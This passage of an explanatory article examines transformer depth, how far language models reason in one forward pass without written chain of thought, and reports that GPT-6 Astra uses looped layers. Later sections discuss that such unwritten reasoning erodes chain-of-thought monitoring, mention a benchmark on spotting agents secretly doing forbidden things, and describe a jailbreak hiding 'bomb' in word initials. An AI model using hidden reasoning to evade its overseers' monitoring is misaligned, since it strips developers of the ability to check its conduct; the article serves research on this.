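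Sanford and colleagues then trained small transformers, with two to six layers and at most 5 million parameters, on tasks of up to 16 hops in strings of 100 letters. The four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer model up to 8, and the six-layer model up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also matched the intermediate jumps in the proof, so these networks had apparently learned to double their reach.

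A recurrent network does worse than a transformer on this task. It needs at least as many layers as there are hops, or a state that grows in proportion to the length of the text. It reads the string once from left to right, before it can determine which letters will matter, so it has to store nearly everything. Yet by the count in the table, its chain may be far longer than a transformer's, so serial depth is a poor stand-in for ability when a task benefits from looking up many things at once.

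Following the supply contract's trail of cross-references is a task of this kind. Following 30 links one by one would take 30 lookups, but in the idealized version of the task a transformer needs only 6 layers. A long chain of references therefore doesn't by itself prove that a task is beyond a single pass.

### Problems that seem to allow no shortcut

Doubling still needs more rounds as the chain gets longer, and there is reason to think no method avoids this. Sanford and colleagues show that transformers are closely related to a standard model of parallel computing, in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. Each round corresponds roughly to a layer. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture says that, in this model, deciding whether N points form one ring or two rings of half the size takes a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to log N. If the conjecture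 is true, no transformer of limited width can make k hops in substantially fewer than log k layers. It was unproved when they relied on it in 2024.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds a similar dividing line using other standard conjectures. Its problems include deciding whether a network of points is connected and tracking a state through a series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers fails at both once the input is long enough, but one whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve them.

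All of these problems allow a shortcut because two steps combine into something as compact as one. Two slips of paper lead to a single locker number, and two swaps of the cups amount to a single rearrangement. Many processes lack this property. For example, 300 switches might all change at every tick, each according to a rule about the positions of some others. A table showing where every possible arrangement ends up two ticks later would need 2^300 entries, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A particular rule may allow a better method, but complexity theorists believe that for the hardest rules, no realistic amount of parallel hardware can replace going through the ticks in order.

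The general form of this belief is the conjecture that NC ≠ P. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in the input size. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors working in parallel can solve much faster, in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input size. If the two classes differ, some problems in P can't be solved that quickly in parallel. In 2026, Sheffield and colleagues still presented limits of this kind as something complexity theorists believe, not as a theorem.

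One of the resistant problems is planning when chance affects the result of each action, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987. A good first move depends on how good the later positions are, and those depend on the moves after them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. This theoretical result comes closest to the everyday idea of thinking something through. But it concerns the hardest cases as problems grow large, so a plan with few stages, or one that resembles thousands of plans in the training data, may fit easily into one pass.

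### Why developers keep the chain short

Longer chains might help with planning, but they are hard to train efficiently. Shah told 80,000 Hours that training is efficient only when the chips can work in parallel. When a model trains on an existing document, it can practice predicting every token at once. The model can compute column 400 before column 399 is finished, because the correct token 399 is already known. A document of 10,000 tokens therefore provides about 10,000 practice predictions in one pass through the layers. A model that fed its final state back into the first layer would need 10,000 passes in a row for the same document.

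Shah's argument, which a commentator summarized as "wide but shallow", concerns only the steps between one written token and the next. It does not imply that a finished memo or proof has to be superficial, though the phrase can suggest this.

The economic argument is also strongest for pretraining, the first and largest phase. Later phases, in which models practice solving problems, already require them to produce long texts token by token, so there is less parallelism to lose. In the interview, recorded by Wiblin on December 4, 2025, Shah gave a second reason to expect models to keep reasoning in words even in these phases. Pretraining makes a model very good at human language, but it would have to learn a private language of numbers almost from scratch. Shah's impression from the research was that feeding such numbers back into a model sometimes made its performance worse. Shah still expected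 models to move beyond human language eventually.

The record so far fits the argument. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open-weight models has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. Under the usual rule for how many parameters to train with a given amount of computing power, depth therefore rises with the eighth root of computing power. If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. By their count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Companies don't publish the depth of their closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth.

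Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran an automatic depth calculator on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them used for each token, and got a depth of 4,096. The same calculator gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. They take this as a sign that the mixture-of-experts design lowers depth, though part of the difference is that their example has 28 layers and Gemma has 48.

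### From theorems to a real model

The theorems about fixed depth describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real model has a maximum input length, and it may have more than enough layers for that length. By the formula of Sanford and colleagues, 18 layers could follow a chain of 128,000 hops, one for each token in the longest text that Gemma 3 27B accepts, and Gemma has 62 layers. If the conjecture holds, a 62-layer transformer must still fail at this task for some length of text, but that length is far beyond anything the model will receive.

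The lower limits also assume a narrow network. The limit for hops applies only to chains up to about the square root of the text's length, or roughly 360 hops for 128,000 tokens, and only if the network's width is less than the number of hops. Gemma's width, 5,376 numbers per position, is far greater than that, so the theory does not rule out that such a wide network could work with even fewer layers.

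A proof that some transformer can solve a task shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Sanford and colleagues trained their networks on nothing but hops, and they acknowledge that nobody has a theory of when training finds such parallel solutions. The experiments in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* are encouraging, because the depth that models needed in practice to learn state tracking closely matched the depth the theory requires. But a language model learns from ordinary text, where questions that take dozens of hops are rare and a good guess often scores as well as a correct derivation. It could have enough depth for thousands of hops and still fail at five, because nothing in its training favored the parallel solution.

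## Do trained models use the layers they have?

A model's architecture limits how many steps it can take in one pass, and training determines how many of those it uses. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, has 80 layers. Each layer could build on the last, so that the model works out one result, uses it to get a second, and so on. But training rewards only better predictions, and the layers could also improve predictions by making dozens of small, similar corrections to a first guess.

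In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked inside trained models to see which of the two happens. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. They also did secondary analyses on Qwen 3, a series of open models from Alibaba.

### What the second half of the layers does

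A layer does not replace the list of numbers at a position. It adds its own output to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If h(l) is the total that layer l receives, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of its attention and its feed-forward block, then

h(l + 1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

A simple measure of a layer's contribution is the size of what it adds, relative to the total:

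contribution(l) = ‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. Most layers before this drop partly cancel what is already in the total, while later layers mostly strengthen it. This is only a hint, because a small addition can still decide between two close candidates.

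Skipping layers gives stronger evidence. Csordás and colleagues ran each problem twice, once normally and once without a particular layer, and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The contrast was sharper when the researchers skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Llama could use the second half's results from earlier tokens when processing later ones, but it seems to make little use of them.

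Skipping a late layer, however, changed the probabilities for the next token about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues examined the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream partway up, as if the model had stopped there. From about the middle of the network, these early predictions began to converge on the final one. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token and does not compute results for further use.

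They then looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. For each layer l, they measured its effect e(l) on the computation at later tokens, and took the average layer number weighted by this effect:

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems, or with the number of hops in questions that chain facts together. It would have risen if the model worked through harder problems in more steps, because later layers would then matter more. In another test, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers erased the information at one token from a given layer upward. In an arithmetic example, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, whether the calculation needed it first or last.

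Their last test compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. They trained a linear map from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one to see which layers hold similar information. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. The larger model seems to spread the same work over more layers. It may still do some new computation, because the layers that match best don't necessarily match perfectly.

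The results on difficulty suggest that these models don't use many more layers for hard problems, but they are poor evidence that the models never combine a few steps. They rest on 20 questions per level, and the expected effect may be tiny. With the doubling method of Sanford and colleagues, going from two hops to four takes one additional layer, which would barely change an average over 80 layers. A harder math problem may also need a longer written answer without any single token being harder to produce.

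### Later tests on other models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The switch from canceling to strengthening mostly came between 56% and 75% of the way through the layers, with no clear trend by model size. It came no later in versions that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. It also came no later on contest math than on everyday sentence completion. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models improved by writing more rather than by computing more per token.

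Hu and colleagues' other measures give different estimates of how many layers the models use. In the 32-billion-parameter models, which have 64 layers, the five most likely tokens at each intermediate layer did not begin to resemble the final five until layers 58 to 61. By that standard, the models use over 90% of their depth. For one small model, a third measure put the transition at layer 1 on grade-school math and layer 24 on contest math. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some measures are unstable, so the popular summary that models waste half their layers is too precise.

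Later layers that only "refine the probabilities" of a few tokens can still determine whether the answer is right. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked four older open models as they answered multiple-choice questions. The models usually moved the options A, B, C and D to the top of their candidate lists in the first half of the layers, and settled on one of them in the second half. As a check, the researchers took the internal state from a different task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative", and copied it into the model while it was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in the later layers.

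The most carefully controlled of these tests found some adaptation to difficulty. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, 2026) gave models short family stories in which a chain of two to ten relationships links one person to another. The answer is always a single token such as "grandson", so the model has to work it out in one pass. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they were also bad at the task. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty more loosely.

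They also trained two families of older models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on 1,000 of these stories. When training could change every weight, the models used more of their layers, and used more for longer chains. But they lost their general ability to produce language and did worse on chains longer than those they had trained on. When training could make only limited changes to the attention operations, the models kept their language ability and could handle longer chains, but showed less sign of adapting the number of layers they used. A general-purpose model may need so many of its layers for ordinary language that few are left for reasoning.

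An experiment by Csordás and colleagues supports this explanation. Small models trained from scratch on math did use more layers for later steps, especially when they were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. On longer multiplication and division problems, training this way raised a standard transformer's accuracy from 41% to 48% and a looped transformer's from 36% to 63%.

All these tests require access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can't run them on the closed models that lead in late 2026. The newest models studied date from 2025. The leading models probably haven't become much deeper since then, but developers now train them far more on hard problems, which could have changed how they use their layers.

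### What the loss rewards

Another line of research asks how much a model's predictions improve with more layers. The usual yardstick is the loss: the average, over all tokens in a text, of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split the loss into parts that depend on width m, number of layers ℓ and amount of training data D:

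L = c₁/m^α + c₂/ℓ^β + c₃/D^γ + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. Fitting this formula to about 200 data points from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models gives β = 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that comes from limited depth.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If ten thermometers have independent errors, the average of their readings has a tenth of the squared error of a single reading. Layers that do roughly the same job could reduce a model's error in the same way. In the Pythia models, each middle layer changes the residual stream by a similar small amount, and this amount shrinks in proportion as the models get deeper. If the extra layers instead built new ideas on old ones, the lower layers of deep and shallow models should look alike, and the deep models should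 have something new above them. *From Words to Amino Acids (2026)* finds similarly weak late layers in most of the protein models it examines, so human language can't be the only cause.

The averaging explanation is less certain than the fit. It relies partly on toy networks without attention. It also describes typical tokens, and a few tokens that need a long chain of steps would barely affect the average.

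Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, go further and argue that extra layers can make a model worse. They trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters and estimated how the best shape changes with computing power C:

best width ∝ C^0.34, best depth ∝ C^0.12

With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 2.2 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep. At the largest size, a model with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298, while a narrower one with 64 layers reached a worse loss of 2.417. The proposed explanation is that the training signal fades on its way down through the network, so the lowest layers learn little when a model is too deep.

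Fahim and Karim derived the two exponents from an assumed formula for the loss rather than measuring them directly. They used only one random seed and one peak learning rate, although deep and shallow networks may need different settings. They give two parameter counts for the 64-layer model, 6.38 and 7.08 billion. Their parameter-counting formula supports the lower count, which makes the deeper model smaller than the shallower one. Their rule for the greatest useful depth also conflicts with their results. It gives about 19 layers for a width of 2,432, but their best 3-billion-parameter model had that width and 40 layers. The experiments make a reasonable case against very narrow, very deep models, but not for Fahim and Karim's suggestion that GPT-3, with 96 layers, was about four times too deep.

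We could learn little about reasoning from even a perfect law for the loss, because most tokens don't require any reasoning. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a long chain of steps, and a deeper model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. That could turn a useless assistant into a good one, but the average loss would fall by only 0.0045, less than a twentieth of the difference in loss between Fahim and Karim's two largest models. A wider model that was slightly better at common phrases could easily have a lower loss than the deeper one.

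Experiments that remove layers from trained models show that this problem is real. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that loss and information retrieval depend mostly on the early layers, while reasoning depends on the middle and late ones. Csordás and colleagues mention earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely lowered its score on a broad knowledge test but did more damage to its math.

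### When training requires depth

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied reasoning directly by training small networks only on artificial math problems. Each problem lists relationships between quantities in random order, such as how the number of backpacks in one room depends on the number in another, and asks for one of the quantities. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrap around at 23. Networks trained on problems with up to 15 operations solved over 99% of new problems with 15 operations and 78% of those with 23 operations, so they had not just memorized solutions.

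*Physics of Language Models* reports that a network with 20 layers and a width of 576 did better than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920, although the wider network was larger. The networks wrote out their solutions, but to avoid useless steps they had to work out which quantities they needed before writing the first line. The researchers could detect this planning in the networks' internal states, and their slides on the study show that higher layers were better at identifying quantities many steps away from the question. Writing out steps did not remove the need for depth, because choosing the first step already took several unwritten ones. When the training solutions also spelled out this planning, the networks needed less depth.

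Davis (2024) objects in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* that the problems are extremely unnatural and can't support broad claims about how language models do math. This is a good reason not to assume a model trained on web text plans the same way. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a transformer to use its layers for successive steps of reasoning, at least when nearly every training example requires such steps.

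### Two paths to one sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the network from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as Texas, and traced how these features activate one another. They then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the real model.

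Their analysis of 36 + 59 gives a concrete picture of wide computation. A person adding on paper starts with 6 + 9, writes 5, carries 1 and then adds the tens. Haiku instead uses two paths at the same time:

- One path estimates the size. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60 and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The other path fixes the last digit. It looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

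One path estimates the sum at about 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. Each path takes only a few steps, and the two can run in parallel. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

Haiku can also use one result to find another within a single pass. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it activates features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. In parallel with this chain, the model uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. *ADAG* (2026) reports that another team found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

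In another case, Haiku computed results in parallel but did not combine them internally. A user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model worked out each letter separately, and its internal state contained no sign of the whole word until it had written it, which helps explain why it did not refuse at once.

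Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were selected from those successes. Short chains are probably easier to trace than long ones, so the lack of long chains in the examples doesn't mean the model has none.

### A lookup table of shallow circuits?

Some AI safety writers combine findings like these into a broader thesis that a language model is in effect a gigantic lookup table of shallow circuits. In their view, training packs a huge number of short procedures into the same weights, and easily detected features of the text determine which ones run. Each procedure finishes within one pass, and the model solves longer problems by writing text that triggers the next procedure. This would explain why models working on a hard task often seem to try one standard strategy after another, and less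 often use the details of a failure to design a new one.

Despite its similar name, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a different claim. It argues that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. By that theory, a model should do much worse at chess with slightly altered rules, because few people have ever played it. Knowing how many steps a network computes in wouldn't tell us whether the theory is true of it.

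Haiku's procedures are more like shared parts that the network can combine in new ways than like a table, which lets it answer questions nobody has asked before. If Haiku had stored "Austin" as the answer to the question about Dallas, exchanging Texas for California inside the model would not have produced "Sacramento". Even the part of the addition circuit that is a real lookup table, the one for last digits, has many uses. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when Haiku predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the publication year of a journal volume. To calculate (4 + 5) × 3, the model looks up 4 + 5 and passes the 9 on to a further step.

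"Shallow" fits better, at least for models trained mainly on general text. The chains that researchers have traced are a few steps long, and late layers contribute little to later tokens. But the family stories and the artificial math problems show that different training produces longer chains in the same kind of network. Today's circuits are therefore shallow partly because of what models are trained to do, and developers could change this without a new architecture. Training models to reason at length may not be enough. Hu and colleagues found that models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 made no more use of their depth, but those models had been trained to write out their steps, which makes long unwritten chains less necessary.

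Short circuits also don't imply simple results, because a model runs a new set of them for every token it writes. Similarly, each step of a computer program is simple, but what the program can do depends on how many steps it runs and how well they work together.

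## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

One way to measure a model's depth is to ask it a question that takes several steps and require an immediate answer. If the answer is a single word, the model has to take all the steps in one forward pass, or nearly so. Unlike skipping layers or tracing circuits, this method works on closed models. However, it is hard to be sure that a model with the right answer took the steps.

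### Chaining facts

Most of these tests use multi-hop questions, which take several steps to answer. To name the spouse of the person who sang "Imagine", you first have to think of John Lennon and then of Yoko Ono. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" may have done the same. But many web pages mention Ono and the song together, so the model may have learned to connect the two directly.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these trios of person, spouse and city, the training also included the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The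 researchers then asked that question about the other 243 trios. The models knew the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

One possible explanation is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. Models seem to store a fact mostly in a few neighboring layers. If Russ's marriage is in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace is in layer 10, the model identifies the spouse too late to look up the city. But if facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into Llama's lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and Llama still failed. So the order can't be the only obstacle.

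The same research shows that models can reason in two steps. They succeeded when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. The complete failure to combine invented facts from separate documents may therefore apply more to facts learned in a short round of extra training than to facts a model has seen in thousands of contexts.

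Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used questions about real facts. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could guess and questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the United States without knowing the year, because Johansson is American and the country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other.

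On the remaining questions, called SOCRATES, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, so the number of hops alone doesn't determine whether a model can answer. The models' internal states also contained the middle step more often for the kinds of question they did well on. Perhaps countries work better as the middle step because ordinary text connects them to many other facts, while people rarely write about what follows from a year alone.

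By January 2026, the best models could also chain facts through numbers. A new test included questions such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of some element. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%. GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 10% of the two-hop questions and 4% of the three-hop questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34% right. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

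The numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question, which helped Gemini. Without them, it scored 46% and 18%. These filler tokens contain no information about the question and don't lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps, but they give the model 300 more positions where it can work in parallel, perhaps by attempting the same lookup in several places. Some of the apparent gain in depth therefore comes from this extra parallel work.

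### Adding facts and chaining them

The January tests also compared width and depth directly. A model adding up several facts, such as one person's age at death and the number of symphonies another person wrote, can recall them all at the same time, but a model chaining facts has to recall them one after another. Models were better at adding than at chaining the same number of facts, although the gap was smaller than the experimenter had expected.

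Adding a single step to a question can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was right 128 times out of 128 when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. It was wrong all 128 times when asked which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Both questions require adding two easily recalled numbers, but the second also requires the model to use the sum to identify an element.

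Opus 4.5 could follow longer chains if it didn't have to remember the facts. When the prompt contained a table of possible answers for each hop, and repeated the tables and the question, the model followed two or three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. A model can look something up in the text at any layer with attention, but can recall a fact only in the layers that store it. The result fits Sanford and colleagues' theoretical work, in which a transformer with few layers can follow a long trail through a text, and suggests that chains of remembered facts fail well before the model runs out of layers.

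### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human time

Hops are a poor unit for measuring other tasks, such as solving an equation or finding a bug. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measures a task by the time a person would need to do it. In this project, led by Redwood Research, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering math, coding, general knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing before answering.

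For some benchmarks, the researchers had data on how long people take with a calculator, pencil and paper. For others they ran small trials. For the rest they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the time, after showing it examples of real human times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k · (ln t − ln h)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The no-CoT time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success without a written chain of thought.

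GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% interval: 167 to 691 days). On software tasks where models may reason in writing, it doubled every 182 days. The two trends were similar until GPT-4. Ward and colleagues infer that most of the gains since then have come from what models write down.

They checked this with a second measure that doesn't depend on human times. It is the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used to solve each question in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer, without writing anything down, questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. The two measures have different weaknesses but gave similar trends, so it is less likely that Claude's guesses about human times produced the result.

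The absolute figure of three minutes is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, and few of the short-answer questions would take a person more than half an hour. Using only questions with measured human times gives a doubling time of 349 days, but with a wider interval of 166 to 1,883 days. Some questions also test recall, so a model may recall an answer that a person would have to work out.

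A time horizon combines different kinds of work into one number. A person might spend three minutes reading a long passage, which a model can process in parallel, or trying a series of puzzle moves, each of which depends on the last. So even a perfectly measured horizon of three minutes would not mean that a model takes as many steps as a person does in that time.

### GPT-6 Astra breaks the trend

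Ward and colleagues expected the horizon to reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, measured Astra's horizon on competition math at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the old rate, an increase of this size would have taken more than three years. OpenAI also found that Astra could do much more without written reasoning, including on tasks where it must immediately answer with a number and so can't hide intermediate steps in its answer.

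*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is a later attempt to repeat the measurement with the Redwood-led project's tasks. As *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows, the gains over GPT-5.5 were very uneven:

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups with up to 10 hops | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
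| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| British A-level exam questions | 69% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle similar to Sudoku) | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite no longer had enough hard tasks to locate its limit. On the fitted curve, Astra's chance of success fell only from 80% to 50% as the time a person would need rose from one minute (its 80% horizon) to 2.5 hours (its 50% horizon), so human time had become a weak guide to how difficult a task was for Astra.

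To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The researchers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data justified assuming total failure, because Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The commenter would conclude only that the horizon, if Astra has one at all, is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would probably fail longer versions of them. This is reasonable for Sudoku, but it leaves open what share of long tasks resemble Sudoku. The evidence for a large jump is good, but the exact figure depends on which tasks one includes.

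Astra's horizons on single benchmarks ranged from about 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on judging from an AI agent's actions whether it was secretly doing something forbidden. People presumably spend much of their time on the second task reading, which a transformer does in parallel. In KenKen, each number a solver fills in limits the next. This difference fits a model that is wide but shallow, though two benchmarks can't establish a general rule.

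Subramani tested chains of facts in September 2026 with 24 newly written prompts. Each went to Astra and Sol at least 20 times, for a total of 540 samples per model, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. In one group of questions, the model had to find the inventor after whom a city's airport is named, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions identified the city in increasingly roundabout ways, which adds one step at a time:

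| How the question identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Einstein's birth city in place of Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the inventor without identifying the city. But Astra can't have relied on that alone, or it would have done equally well on all four versions. The last drop in accuracy is striking because the added step, recalling Einstein's birthplace, is easy. Astra completes the other five steps more often than not, but loses most of its accuracy when this one is added.

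Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two to three. Astra was more reliable with familiar facts. It was right every time on a question that led from a flag's description to a country, its national drink, the grain in that drink and a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters. Sol got this question right once in 20 attempts. Repeating a question 20 or 50 times measures accuracy on that question well, but 24 questions from one person can't represent multi-hop reasoning in general.

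Both models failed every time they had to decode a short message using a worked example of the code. Subramani also estimates that the questions Astra often misses would take people who know the relevant facts less than two minutes. Astra therefore fails at some two-minute chains of facts, even though its horizon on competition math is about half an hour. More of a model's reasoning may now be hidden from developers who read its written reasoning to check what it is doing. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

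### How looping works

Days before the release, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra was a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. This method is also called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that OpenAI used it for part of the model, and that the company's researchers said they had limited how much they used it. A few days after the release, Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra used looping but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would also fit a model with more layers and no looping.

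Raschka explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model with 22 layers. A token's numbers pass through all 22 layers, then through the same layers again. The chain is 44 layers long, but the model stores only 22 sets of weights. Looping saves memory but little computation, because each repeated layer takes about as much computation as a new one would. Other models loop more, such as ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking, which runs 48 layers four times for a chain of 192.

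Looping might help with chains of facts by more than the added length suggests, because the model gets another chance to use facts stored in layers it has already passed. Suppose Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20. On the first run, the model finds the spouse in layer 20, too late to look up the birthplace. On the second run, it can use that result when it reaches layer 10 again.

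We can estimate how large this effect could be by assuming that each fact in a chain of n sits in one randomly chosen layer. The facts are then in the right order with probability 1/n!, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. With two runs through the same layers, the model can complete the chain if it has to go back at most once, which has probability (2^n − n)/n!.

| Facts in the chain | One run | Two runs |
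|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

In this simple picture, doubling the depth with new layers would not improve the odds unless some facts were stored in more than one place. Looping the existing layers would let a model connect about four facts instead of two or three, which is close to the difference between Sol and Astra. But real models do seem to store some facts more than once, since Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions. OpenAI also apparently looped only part of Astra. Llama failed even when its facts were in the right order, which shows that a model may not connect facts when it could.

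### Looping, better training or leaked answers?

Subramani favors looping as the explanation for Astra's jump. A loop gives the model a second chance at stored facts, and it can also carry far more information back to the lower layers than a single written token can. Raschka describes 2025 experiments on smaller models that give this explanation some support. Reusing layers improved multi-step math but barely changed how much a model could memorize. Astra's results partly match this pattern, with gains of 37 points on the lookup task and 9 on the A-level questions. But GPT-5.5 already did well on the A-levels, which left Astra less room to improve, and Astra's small gain on Sudoku doesn't fit.

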